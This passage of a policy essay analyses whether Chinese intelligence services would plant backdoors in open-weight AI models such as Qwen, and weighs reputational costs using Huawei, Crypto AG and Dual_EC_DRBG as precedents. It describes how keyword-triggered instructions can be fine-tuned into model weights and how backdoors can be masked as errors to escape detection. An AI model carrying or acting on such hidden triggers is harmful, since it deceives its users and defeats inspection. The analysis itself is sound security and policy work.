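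*S* could also shrink over the years Beijing is considering. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without weights. If foreigners came to rely less on Chinese open-weight models, a backdoor in an older model would probably do less damage to Beijing.

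Officials would have to rely on their own estimates, which could be badly wrong. If they thought *h* was 2 percent when it was really 10 percent, they would calculate a threshold of 18 instead of the correct 65, and approve a backdoor worth 30. Microsoft may make such officials more cautious by publishing its scanner's results, even before the scanner has caught anyone. But officials can also learn from those results which kinds of backdoor the scanner is likely to miss.

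## Does Beijing protect the international credibility of its technology companies?

Chinese leaders deny that their companies spy, and state media defend the country's AI labs against foreign accusations. But the government also opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its New York listing, and it makes AI models follow the party line despite foreign objections. Beijing clearly wants Chinese technology to have a good reputation abroad, but how much it would give up for one is less clear, because most of its efforts to protect that reputation have required little sacrifice.

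### Denials and pledges

Li Keqiang, then China's premier, made the highest-level denial in March 2019, when a reporter asked whether Beijing told Chinese companies to spy on other countries. "We did not do that and will not do that in the future," he answered, according to PBS's *China's premier denies Beijing tells tech companies to spy*. An official summary, China Daily's *Highlights of Premier Li's news conference* (2019), adds that such spying would not be consistent with Chinese law. That claim is hard to reconcile with the National Intelligence Law, and SecurityWeek noted at the time that a new legal duty to help the government with national security had increased foreign worries.

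Li had economic reasons to defend Chinese companies. The United States, Australia and others had restricted the use of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and Washington was urging its allies to do the same. China's growth had fallen to its lowest rate in three decades, and Beijing was trying to end a tariff war. Li's answer shows that the companies' reputation abroad mattered enough for the premier to defend it. It is almost no evidence of whether they spied, because a government that used them for spying would have given the same answer.

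Beijing made a similar promise in writing in September 2020, when foreign minister Wang Yi announced a Global Initiative on Data Security. Many observers saw it as a reply to the Clean Network, a Trump administration programme to keep Chinese technology out of the world's internet infrastructure, according to DigiChina's *China’s ‘Global Data Security Initiative’* (2022). The official English text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), says technology providers "should not install backdoors in their products and services to illegally obtain users' data", or to control or manipulate users' systems. This would cover most of what a spy might want from a compromised AI model.

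However, the clause is addressed to companies and does not mention the intelligence services that might give them orders. It also covers only obtaining data "illegally", without specifying which country's law applies, so an official could argue that an order under Chinese law was legal.

A more relevant clause says that states "shall not obtain data located in other States through companies or individuals" without those states' permission. An MSS operation that used Alibaba's models to copy files from a German manufacturer would plainly violate it. This is the only place in the list where the drafters wrote "shall" instead of "should", but they introduced the whole list as things they "would like to suggest".

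Beijing ended its *Global Initiative on Data Security* (Xinhua, 2020) by asking other governments to confirm the initiative's commitments through agreements. The Arab League reached one with China in March 2021, and DigiChina lists Russia, Pakistan, Tanzania, Ecuador and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations among the initiative's supporters. Chinese officials promoted the initiative much less during the rest of 2021. One two-party version in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of cyber policies, omits the word "backdoors" and says instead that companies should not "exploit" their products to obtain data illegally. This wording could cover more kinds of misuse, but it is vaguer, so a government accused of planting a backdoor would find it easier to dispute that it had broken the commitment.

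The Foreign Ministry used the same qualification about legality in February 2025, after some South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek. Its spokesperson said China had never required companies to collect or store data "in an illegal manner" and never would (Global Times, *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally*, 2025).

None of these promises came with inspections or penalties. Like the AI pledges of 2023, they would make a proven backdoor more embarrassing, but an official confident that nobody would find the backdoor could ignore them. A more convincing promise would require Beijing to give something up immediately, for example by legally exempting AI labs from intelligence requests or letting foreign auditors examine their training data.

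### Huawei

Huawei is the best-known test of these denials because foreign governments have long suspected it. The company says it does not help Chinese intelligence, and its founder has said he would refuse official requests for customers' secrets. Sharma writes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor exploited for state espionage. Two press reports come closest to describing one.

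In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had been sending data to servers in Shanghai every night for about five years. China had paid for the building, and Huawei had supplied technology for it. Le Monde relied on anonymous sources inside the African Union. Chinese and African Union officials denied the story, and Huawei denied any part in the alleged transfers.

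If Le Monde's sources were right, somebody arranged large secret transfers of data to China, but the newspaper did not establish who did it or whether they used a flaw in Huawei's equipment. A state that pays for an entire building has many other ways to get into its network. The African Union's denial isn't conclusive either, since many of its members depend on Chinese loans and its leaders had reason to avoid a public quarrel.

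The Australian case is more relevant to AI models because it involved an altered product. Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that a Huawei software update had carried malicious code into an Australian telecommunications network around 2012. The code reportedly recorded communications, sent them to China and deleted itself after a few days. Former officials told Bloomberg that Australian intelligence had blamed Chinese spies working among Huawei's technicians. Huawei and the Chinese government denied the account, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's senior managers knew of the operation.

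Bloomberg's account rests largely on what former officials said about classified briefings, and nobody has published the code. Its sources were numerous and some had held senior posts, so it deserves more weight than a rumour, but outsiders can't check it. If true, it seriously weakens the argument that reputation deters sabotage. Chinese intelligence would have used a leading company's update to attack a customer while that company was trying to win contracts across the West. The company's managers would not have known, so their commercial interest in avoiding sabotage could not have stopped it.

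Huawei suffered badly even without public proof of a backdoor, when the United States and several of its allies shut it out. According to Sharma, the US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, then added another $3 billion when approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. Yet many poorer countries kept buying from Huawei, and it is still the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. A backdoor scandal in AI might divide users in much the same way, although a proven backdoor would give poorer countries a stronger reason to leave than they had with Huawei.

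Beijing has gone beyond denials in defending Huawei. After Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Washington's request in December 2018, China detained two Canadians for almost three years and released them on the day Canada let her go. China denied that the cases were connected, but few people in Canada believed it. The episode badly damaged relations with Canada, which suggests that Beijing will sometimes accept serious diplomatic harm to protect a national champion.

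Beijing protected Meng at the expense of Huawei's credibility, though. Foreigners who feared that Huawei was an arm of the Chinese state could point to how far the state had gone for one of the company's executives. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, treats the case as a success. In July 2026 he warned the founders of Moonshot and DeepSeek to stay away from the United States and its closest intelligence partners in case they were detained as Meng had been, according to HK01's *胡錫進籲楊植麟、梁文鋒暫勿赴美 憂遭羅織罪名成「孟晚舟2.0」* (2026). He argued that China was strong enough to protect them, but did not address whether foreigners would trust their models more as a result.

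### The defence of Chinese AI in 2026

Chinese state media began defending the AI labs in earnest when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. American officials accused the company of large-scale unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Global Times editorial *Why have China’s large AI models taken the world by storm* dismissed the talk of theft as a double standard, since Western labs also train on Chinese material. It also described K3 as the "collective achievement" of China's AI industry, which made Moonshot's reputation a national concern.

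On 27 July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce published *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its first direct response to the accusations against Moonshot, according to CSET, which translated the statement. The ministry said the Americans had no evidence, claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests. Two days later *全量开源！中国AI模型力破西方偏见* (2026), from the state broadcaster's channel CCTV4, presented K3's open release as a victory over Western bias. It also mentioned that Hugging Face had turned to a Zhipu model after the attack by OpenAI's agents.

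The Foreign Ministry has been just as quick to respond. In September, America's NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). She has also rejected a British warning that China would probably use AI frequently for hacking by 2028, saying that Britain was pouring "new wine" into the "old bottle" of cyberattack claims (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*).

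Most of this campaign concerned copying or hacking. Neither accusation implies that a Chinese lab has hidden anything in its models, so Beijing barely addressed backdoors in its replies. It came closest on 1 September, when *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) replied in Global Times to several security claims, including one by the American firm Frontier Security that K3 could get around safeguards and reach information outside the limits of a test. Such behaviour would be worrying, but it doesn't involve a planted trigger.

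Gao and Huang responded mainly by questioning the critics' motives. They quoted researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who called security tests by think tanks, universities and private firms "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect". They had some evidence that people in Washington wanted to frighten users. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had written in July that the government did not need to ban open-source AI, because agencies could issue informal guidance that created "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

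A critic with a political motive can still be right about a security flaw. If Chinese officials and state media call every unwelcome test a smear, they will probably say the same about a test that finds a real backdoor, and people who already believe them may dismiss good evidence. The campaign shows that Beijing values the labs' reputation, but it could also reduce what Beijing expects to lose from sabotage, because some foreign audiences would be harder to convince that Beijing was guilty.

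Chinese officials also appear to worry about how the models behave abroad even when they are not responding to an accusation. Cotidianul's *De ce modelele de I.A. din China ar putea amenința Partidul Comunist*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times analysis from July 2026, reports that the party fears the government could be held responsible if Chinese systems got out of control in other countries. This is an outside account of what Chinese leaders think, but if it is accurate, officials already expect foreigners to blame Beijing for harm done by a private company's model.

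### The dispute with Nvidia

Chinese officials also know from their own treatment of Nvidia how much a suspected backdoor can hurt a supplier. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The CAC pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking technology as "already mature". Neither point proved that the H20 contained such a function. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and that nobody could access or control them remotely.

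The regulator told Nvidia to submit materials proving that the chips posed no data security threat to Chinese users, according to China Daily's *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025). This is very hard to do, since tests that find no backdoor can't rule one out. Alibaba would have the same difficulty if a foreign regulator asked it for such proof about Qwen.

Many news organisations then reported that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had rebuked Nvidia. Jiang (2025), in *'How can we trust you?'*, described a People's Daily opinion piece, published a day after Nvidia's denial, that urged the company to prove its products safe. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, a research group, objected that the piece had never appeared in the printed newspaper. A young editor named Meng Fanzhe had posted it with a video on one of the newspaper's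 social media accounts, signing off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy".

Bandurski argues that this difference matters because the newspaper uses the formal label "People's Daily commentator" when it wants to convey the leadership's agreed view, and Meng avoided that label. Bandurski thinks the post was a way to make Nvidia "squirm", and that foreign journalists added to the pressure by treating it as a statement from the leadership. The question about trust was closer to a calculated provocation than an official statement, though the regulator's summons was official.

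His caution also applies to the defence of Kimi K3. He describes Global Times as a combative offshoot of People's Daily that often attacks when the main newspaper stays calm. The Commerce Ministry's statement is therefore better evidence of what the Chinese leadership wanted than Global Times editorials are.

Nvidia published a post in English and Chinese repeating that its chips had no backdoors, but another commentary soon called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, according to The Daily Star's *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*. In late August, an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) noted that China had not banned the chip outright and predicted that the warnings would not stop Chinese companies from buying it. Within a month, Fortune (2025) reported a Chinese ban on purchases and a fall in Nvidia's share price. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's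 AI chips, rose 7.1 percent the same day.

Beijing may well have acted for industrial reasons. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the China Daily editorial accused Washington of approving H20 sales to hold back Huawei's Ascend line. The ban shows that officials understood how useful a backdoor claim could be to a supplier's rivals, though not that anyone in Beijing believed this one. Those officials would have to expect Washington to use evidence of a real backdoor in a Chinese model at least as forcefully.

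### Didi and the limits of protection

In the Didi case, Beijing put control at home ahead of a company's standing abroad. Didi raised about $4.4 billion when it listed in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a cybersecurity review of the company, and two days later it ordered app stores in China to remove Didi's app. Didi's shares fell by about a fifth on the next day of trading in New York. The company left the exchange in June 2022, and the following month the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking Chinese data laws.

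Officials investigated Didi publicly instead of raising their concerns quietly and letting its new shareholders sell in an orderly way. The investigation also frightened investors in other Chinese technology companies. A state that accepted such certain and immediate damage to keep control of data might also risk damage in return for valuable intelligence.

Didi is good evidence that Beijing sometimes puts security above corporate reputation, but it doesn't show how officials would weigh an ordinary intelligence operation. Most of Didi's passengers were in China, so the confidence it lost abroad was that of investors, and few foreigners had to decide whether to let its software into their offices. The regulator was also trying to stop a company from exposing Chinese data to foreigners, and a backdoor in an AI model would serve a very different purpose. Protecting data at home is a priority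 for the whole Chinese leadership, whereas spying on one more foreign company might matter only to the service doing it.

### Censorship as a cost Beijing accepts

Political control of AI models is a more direct test, because it affects the same products that Beijing promotes abroad. In 2023 the CAC issued interim rules for generative AI services. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, the rules require models to respect "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the image of the state. The rules cover training data as well as the models' answers.

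A company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before the public in China can use it. It has to explain how it selected and labelled its data, supply its test questions and list at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. The regulator's staff reportedly also test the model. A 2025 technical standard lists 31 security risks, and companies must ask the model at least 2,000 questions about them, according to Colville in the China Media Project newsletter *_China_Chatbot_26*.

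These rules apply to services in China, but most of the models Chinese companies export are the ones they filed at home or adapted versions of them. Foreign users therefore get some of the political control too. That may suit Beijing, which wants foreigners to hear its views, but the labs would probably export the political control anyway to avoid the expense of training a separate model for foreigners.

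Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found official guidance in models from all ten. This guidance includes selecting what to tell the user as well as refusing some questions. Developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency paid for the study. Because the study was qualitative, it shows that the guidance is widespread but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

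The control is also inconsistent. Colville asked DeepSeek's R1-0528 five times to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. It gave the party line three times and a fairly neutral answer twice, even recommending the World Uyghur Congress, an exile group that often criticises Beijing. He noted that Chinese companies add another layer of censorship to their own apps and websites. When people run DeepSeek's model themselves, it answers questions about the Tiananmen massacre that the website refuses, though it still follows the official line.

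Research from July 2026 suggests that some derivatives lose the censorship altogether. Albergotti reported that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a smaller model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers expected it to pick up some of DeepSeek's tendencies. They compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention China, and had AI models from four other labs judge the answers. DeepSeek's model refused sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured Beijing, but the smaller model did not inherit this behaviour.

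CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not explain why the censorship disappeared. Its result doesn't necessarily contradict Colville and colleagues' finding, because a model trained on another's answers may inherit less than one that starts from the Chinese weights. CTGT also did not test whether a hidden trigger would disappear in the same way.

A study in Nature, described by Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, supports Remler's point that political answers can come from training data without anyone engineering them. The researchers found that Chinese state media also enters American companies' training data. When they gave one of Meta's models 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of cases.

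Still, the censorship rules are public, and Beijing has kept them while foreign critics use them to argue against Chinese AI. It evidently accepts some damage to the models' reputation in return for political control. The damage seems small so far, since censorship has not stopped foreigners from adopting the models. Beijing's acceptance of that damage is therefore weak evidence that it would risk the much greater damage of a proven backdoor.

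Beijing's censorship of models is an imperfect guide to whether it would sabotage them for two other reasons. Censorship helps the party stay in power, which its leaders value more than almost anything they could learn from a foreign company's files. Buyers can also see the censorship and decide in advance whether they mind it, which they couldn't do with a hidden trigger.

The filing system shows that the state has regular contact with the labs before a model reaches the Chinese public and can make them change what the model says. But the CAC can openly defend censorship as a matter of Chinese law, which Beijing could not do for a backdoor after promising other governments that companies should not install them.

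## Would the security services take the labs' reputation into account?

The Chinese agencies that would use a backdoor are separate from those that promote the labs abroad. An intelligence officer who decided alone might therefore give full weight to the access a backdoor would provide and very little to the damage to the labs' reputation.

### Who would gain and who would pay?

The MSS and the military's cyber units would get the access. According to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026), the MSS reports to the Communist Party's top political-legal body. The military answers to a separate party commission, which Xi chairs. Neither has to sell AI models or recruit members for WAICO.

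Most of the damage would fall on other parts of the state. The Ministry of Commerce, which told Washington it had no evidence against Moonshot, would be less credible the next time it issued a denial. The Foreign Ministry would have to explain why China had broken its pledges on backdoors, and the planning ministry would struggle to interest developing countries in its open-source projects. The industry ministry would see Chinese software lose customers, with the labs losing the most business.

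The interests of the internet regulator, the CAC, are less clear. It would have to explain how it had registered a sabotaged model, but it also has security duties. According to *Red Lines*, China's 2023 rules on generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. An intelligence service could therefore try to use the regulator to gain access to a lab, even though the regulator would share the embarrassment if the plan became public.

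These agencies already have different aims for open models. Homeland Security Newswire notes that the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems and that China's standards body began drafting rules on how labs release open models and others reuse them. Chinese officials were warning American officials against banning Chinese open-source models, according to Antena 3's *Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report from September 2026. An exposed backdoor would ruin the case against a ban, but the diplomats making that case would probably not know about the operation beforehand.

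The MSS also has more than one decision-maker. US prosecutors have accused provincial state security departments in Hainan and Hubei of hacking foreign targets through front companies. In March 2025 they charged employees of i-Soon, a private contractor that allegedly billed Chinese security agencies $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Prosecutors say i-Soon sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. Damage to Alibaba's reputation would hardly affect a contractor like that.

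Having many such offices raises the chance that one of them takes the risk. Suppose ten offices could each tamper with a model, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of deciding to. The chance that at least one would do so is about 40 percent.

In practice, few offices could tamper with a champion lab's official release. They would need someone inside the lab, and the labs' leaders are well connected. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, for example, attended a meeting with Xi in February 2025. If a provincial officer pressed such a company too hard, it might complain to Beijing. But he could recruit an engineer without telling the managers, as Chinese spies reportedly did with Huawei technicians in Australia.

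China's leaders can overrule the MSS only on operations they hear about, even if Remler is right in *Red Lines* that the party-state tolerates no independent power centres. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and the secretary of state called off a visit to Beijing that both governments had wanted. President Biden later said that Xi had not known the balloon was there. Beijing maintained that it was a civilian weather balloon, and outsiders can't verify what Xi knew. If Biden was right, part of the Chinese state damaged Xi's diplomacy without asking him.

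### Adding the agency's share of the loss

The decision rule compares the gain from a backdoor with the loss that Beijing as a whole should expect. To allow for a divided state, let *k* be the share of that loss which the deciding agency feels. The agency then has reason to leave the model alone only if

*G < k × a × [1 − (1 − h)^T] × S*

The other quantities keep their earlier meanings. The table uses a credibility stake of 100, a ten-year horizon and certain attribution.

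| Share of the loss the agency feels | Threshold with a 10% yearly risk of discovery | Threshold with a 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 65 | 18 |
| Half | 33 | 9 |
| A fifth | 13 | 4 |
| A twentieth | 3 | 1 |

With a 10 percent yearly risk of discovery, a backdoor worth 30 would bring China as a whole an expected loss greater than its value. But an agency that felt only a fifth of the loss would go ahead with any backdoor worth more than 13. It would turn down one worth 30 only if it felt at least 46 percent of the loss.

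Nobody outside the Chinese government can measure *k*, and it need not be small. If exposure would end the minister's career, he might feel the loss more than China does. That would put *k* above 1 and make him refuse even operations that would benefit the country. The agency may also feel only part of the gain, since a stolen chip design mainly helps a chipmaker. An agency that felt a fifth of both the gain and the loss would make the same choice as a leader who felt all of both. An agency is more worrying if it gets the credit for the intelligence while others bear the loss.

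### Crypto AG

Intelligence services have put other people's credibility at risk for their own purposes before. DW reported that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970. They went on to run Crypto AG together, a Swiss company that was one of the world's leading makers of encryption machines. According to Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, the two services and the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, influenced whom the company hired, designed its technology and weakened its codes.

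They gained a great deal of intelligence from Crypto, which sold equipment to more than 120 countries over the decades, generally supplying secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. At times, including in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. American spies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during Iran's war with Iraq and could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic.

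The public didn't learn the full story until February 2020, half a century after the agreement, although customers had been suspicious for much of that time. In 1982, Argentina concluded that its Crypto machines had compromised its communications during the Falklands War. An adviser whom the intelligence services had placed in the company flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated device, and the Argentines kept buying. The services had also agreed that the weaknesses must pass the usual statistical tests and, if found, be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". A Chinese service that designed a backdoor on the same principle would reduce the chances of both discovery and attribution.

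The evidence is unusually good for an intelligence operation. Miller drew on a 96-page internal CIA history and a German oral history. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, obtained its own copy of the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, though it found mistakes about Switzerland (*Fall Crypto AG*, 2020). The evidence that the CIA stayed involved until 2018 is weaker, because it comes from current and former officials rather than the histories. The people who called the operation a triumph had helped to run it.

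Since Crypto was Swiss, the Americans and Germans were risking mainly Switzerland's reputation, so their example is weak evidence of how a service treats its own country's companies. The Swiss service's behaviour is more relevant. Beginning in autumn 1993, it learned that foreign spies owned Crypto and that the company was exporting weak machines. It let this continue and collected technical details so that it could break the codes too, and later did so with American consent.

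The Swiss service also kept the operation from successive Swiss defence ministers. GPDel observed that companies based in Switzerland benefit abroad from its image as a neutral state, so the service was using a national asset without consulting the politicians responsible for it. Swissinfo reports that the government of the day learned of the affair only in autumn 2019. The service's silence is easier to understand because it had not rigged the machines itself, but it had ample opportunity to ask whether the intelligence was worth the risk to Switzerland.

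The operation's exposure harmed people who had little say in it. Swiss officials suspended the general export licences of Crypto's successor companies, and GPDel found no legal justification for the suspension. Many former employees had sold or repaired rigged machines without knowing they were rigged.

The BND left the operation in the early 1990s because it thought the risk of exposure had become too great. The CIA bought the German share and carried on. The two services had worked on the same operation for more than 20 years and still disagreed about whether it was worth the risk, so outsiders couldn't predict what the MSS would do even from a good estimate of the danger.

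### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

The United States also risked the credibility of its own standards agency, NIST. In 2006, NIST approved four methods of producing the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. The NSA had helped to develop one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The method relied on two published constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and a short stretch of the generator's output, they could predict the rest and break encryption that depended on it. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a conference in August 2007 that this backdoor was possible, but they couldn't show that anyone had kept the secret number.

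NIST left the method in its standard for more than six years after their talk. In September 2013, The New York Times reported that files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the NSA had written the standard and become its sole editor. NIST advised people to stop using the method and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security, an American company, $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

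The NSA's gain is much less clear than in the Crypto case. The leaked files are strong evidence that the NSA controlled the standard, and most cryptographers infer that it held the secret number. But nobody has published the number or a message that the NSA read using it.

Openness worked only partly in this case. Outsiders spotted the weakness about a year after publication, but only a leak from inside the NSA persuaded NIST to act. If researchers found a suspicious trigger in Qwen, they might likewise wait years for proof of who put it there, while many users kept using the model.

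An intelligence service can suffer some of the damage itself, as the NSA eventually did. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected two new encryption methods that the agency had designed, after experts from several countries, including American allies, questioned its motives. But the rejection came 12 years after NIST had approved Dual_EC_DRBG, too late to worry an official who expected to have retired or changed jobs by then.

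A rival service may also have used the method against American customers. The network company Juniper used it in its firewalls. In 2012, intruders replaced one of the constants with their own, which could have let them read protected traffic. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation had linked the intrusion to a Chinese state-backed hacking group. If so, Chinese hackers know from experience that one country can take over another's backdoor. That should worry the MSS, which also has to protect the Chinese offices that run Qwen and DeepSeek.

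Neither precedent closely matches a backdoor in Qwen. Crypto sold sealed machines from a neutral country, and its secret owners could decide which customers got the weak ones. Dual_EC_DRBG was open to inspection, but it was an obscure part of a technical standard, and no American president had promoted it abroad. Alibaba publishes the same model for everyone, and Chinese leaders have made models like it part of their diplomacy. A Chinese official who approved a backdoor would have more to lose than the officials who approved either operation. The precedents are better evidence that intelligence services can ignore a supplier's reputation than that the MSS would do so here.

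### Does anyone in China have to weigh the damage?

The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for weighing intelligence against this sort of damage. The White House published its current charter in November 2017. When a government agency learns of a software flaw that isn't publicly known, officials decide whether to tell the maker so it can be fixed, or keep it secret for spying and police work.

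The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other participants. They say whether they have an interest in it and whether they agree with the agency's recommendation. If they can't agree, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The State, Commerce and Treasury departments sit on the board alongside the CIA and the Defense Department.

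Its members consider how dangerous the flaw is to users and how useful it is for intelligence. They must also consider how the government's relations with industry and other countries would suffer if people learned that it had known about the flaw. The process raises *k* in the decision rule, because departments that would bear the loss get a say before anyone takes the risk.

It is far from a complete safeguard, because it deals with flaws that agencies find or acquire and wouldn't obviously cover a plan to plant one. Agencies can also vote to keep dangerous flaws secret. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, former officials told The Washington Post, before hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in 2017. Others then used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

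No comparable Chinese process is publicly known. China has high-level bodies that could settle such disputes, including a National Security Commission that Xi chairs, but there is no public sign that the Commerce Ministry gets a vote on MSS operations. Such a process could exist in secret, as an earlier version of the American one did for several years.

China's published rules on software flaws give the security services an advantage. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry ministry and the police ministry issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker.

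In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares the reports with China's national cyber emergency centre, whose partners include the Beijing bureau of the MSS. The MSS also runs its own national vulnerability database. This is good evidence that the ministry can see many flaws early, when vendors may not have fixed them, but weaker evidence that the MSS uses them for hacking. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of unknown flaws, but it inferred this largely from the timing.

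This system has already affected Alibaba. In November 2021 one of its cloud engineers discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. That was the right thing to do by international standards, but the industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

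That punishment makes it harder to separate the ministries that spy from those that promote Chinese products. The industry ministry wants Alibaba to succeed, but it publicly disciplined the company for an act that would have reassured foreign customers. Its reason was defensible, since Chinese networks were also at risk and officials needed to know. But the published rules contain no instruction for officials to consider how their treatment of a flaw will affect foreigners' trust in a Chinese product.

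### What the MSS has said about poisoned models

The MSS understands how model backdoors work, because it warned the Chinese public on 21 April 2026 that malicious actors could embed triggered instructions in a model's weights by fine-tuning it, or by tampering with plug-ins and interfaces. Certain keywords would then make the model produce predetermined false information. The ministry added that routine checks would have trouble finding such instructions, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News.

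The ministry presented all this as a threat to China. It said data poisoning might involve espionage and that hostile foreign forces could use it to spread political rumours. It told AI companies to check the sources of their training text and keep records so they could trace it. Trivium China (2026) summed up the message as "Model security is national security." The CAC soon began a four-month campaign against AI abuses that also covered poisoned data, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026).

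The ministry has issued similar warnings about AI. In July 2025 it said that criminals and other malicious users could turn AI into a "hidden weapon" (Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025)). In June 2026 it warned of data leaks from services that give people in China access to American models, as The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reported. In public, at least, the ministry presents itself as a protector of Chinese users when it writes about AI.

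That protective role is a reason for restraint, since those users run the same models as foreigners. If labs follow the advice to trace their data, an engineer who slipped poisoned examples into a model's training data would also be more likely to leave a record. But a service that thinks routine checks miss such backdoors will expect a low risk of discovery. If one were found, Beijing could cite the April warning and blame foreign saboteurs.

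The ministry warned that poisoning could harm political security, the nation's data and public welfare. It did not mention harm to the reputation of Chinese AI abroad. Little can be concluded from this omission, since the warning was for a Chinese audience and an exporter's problems might have seemed irrelevant, but the warning gives no support to the idea that the ministry thinks about the labs' foreign customers.

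The minister, Chen Yixin, has come a little closer to the language of the ministries that promote the labs. In a September 2026 article on AI for the CAC's journal, he echoed China's case for open models, warning that countries ahead in AI might monopolise technical standards and build closed-source ecosystems (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). He also called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig, *2026*, 2026). Chen evidently knows that AI is supposed to help China grow and compete, but he doesn't say in the article how far he would limit his own agency's operations to protect that goal.

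### Would the decision go to Xi?

A good reply is that open-source AI has become too important for the MSS to put at risk on its own initiative. Xi has publicly praised openness, and in September 2026 he proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of emerging economies and invited its members to join WAICO (InternetUA's *ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю* (2026)). Chen worked under Xi years ago in Zhejiang province and began his AI article with a long account of Xi's instructions. He would have to be very careless to risk humiliating his patron without permission.

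If the decision did reach Xi, he would have to weigh the whole loss. Cotidianul quotes Trivium's Kendra Schaefer as saying that China has spent 20 years trying to make its technology as attractive to other countries as America's. A leader who had attached his name to that effort would have an obvious reason to refuse a routine spying operation that might end it.

But he would have to know about the operation first. Officers are more likely to seek his approval for a plan to sabotage Alibaba's flagship model than for a contractor's quiet work on a smaller model, which might have more downloads. Some subordinates might also choose not to tell him so that he could honestly deny knowing. The Swiss intelligence service kept its ministers uninformed for about 26 years in a democracy with parliamentary oversight, and the MSS has less reason to fear exposure by journalists or legislators.

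Xi's own priorities don't guarantee that he would refuse, either. According to United Daily News, Matt Sheehan says the Chinese system puts security first, especially under Xi. Sheehan was explaining why Beijing might restrict dangerous models, but the same priority could make Xi cautious about a backdoor that another country might exploit. It could also persuade him to approve one that promised a decisive advantage in a war over Taiwan.

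Xi would feel both the full gain and the full loss. With a 10 percent yearly risk of discovery, his involvement would raise the threshold from 13 back to 65. He should then refuse a backdoor worth 30, but one worth 80 would still seem to justify the risk.

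## What could weaken the restraint?

The threshold for sabotage depends on how much Beijing values open models and how soon it expects a war. Both can change after a leader has decided not to sabotage the models.

### Proposals to close the most advanced models

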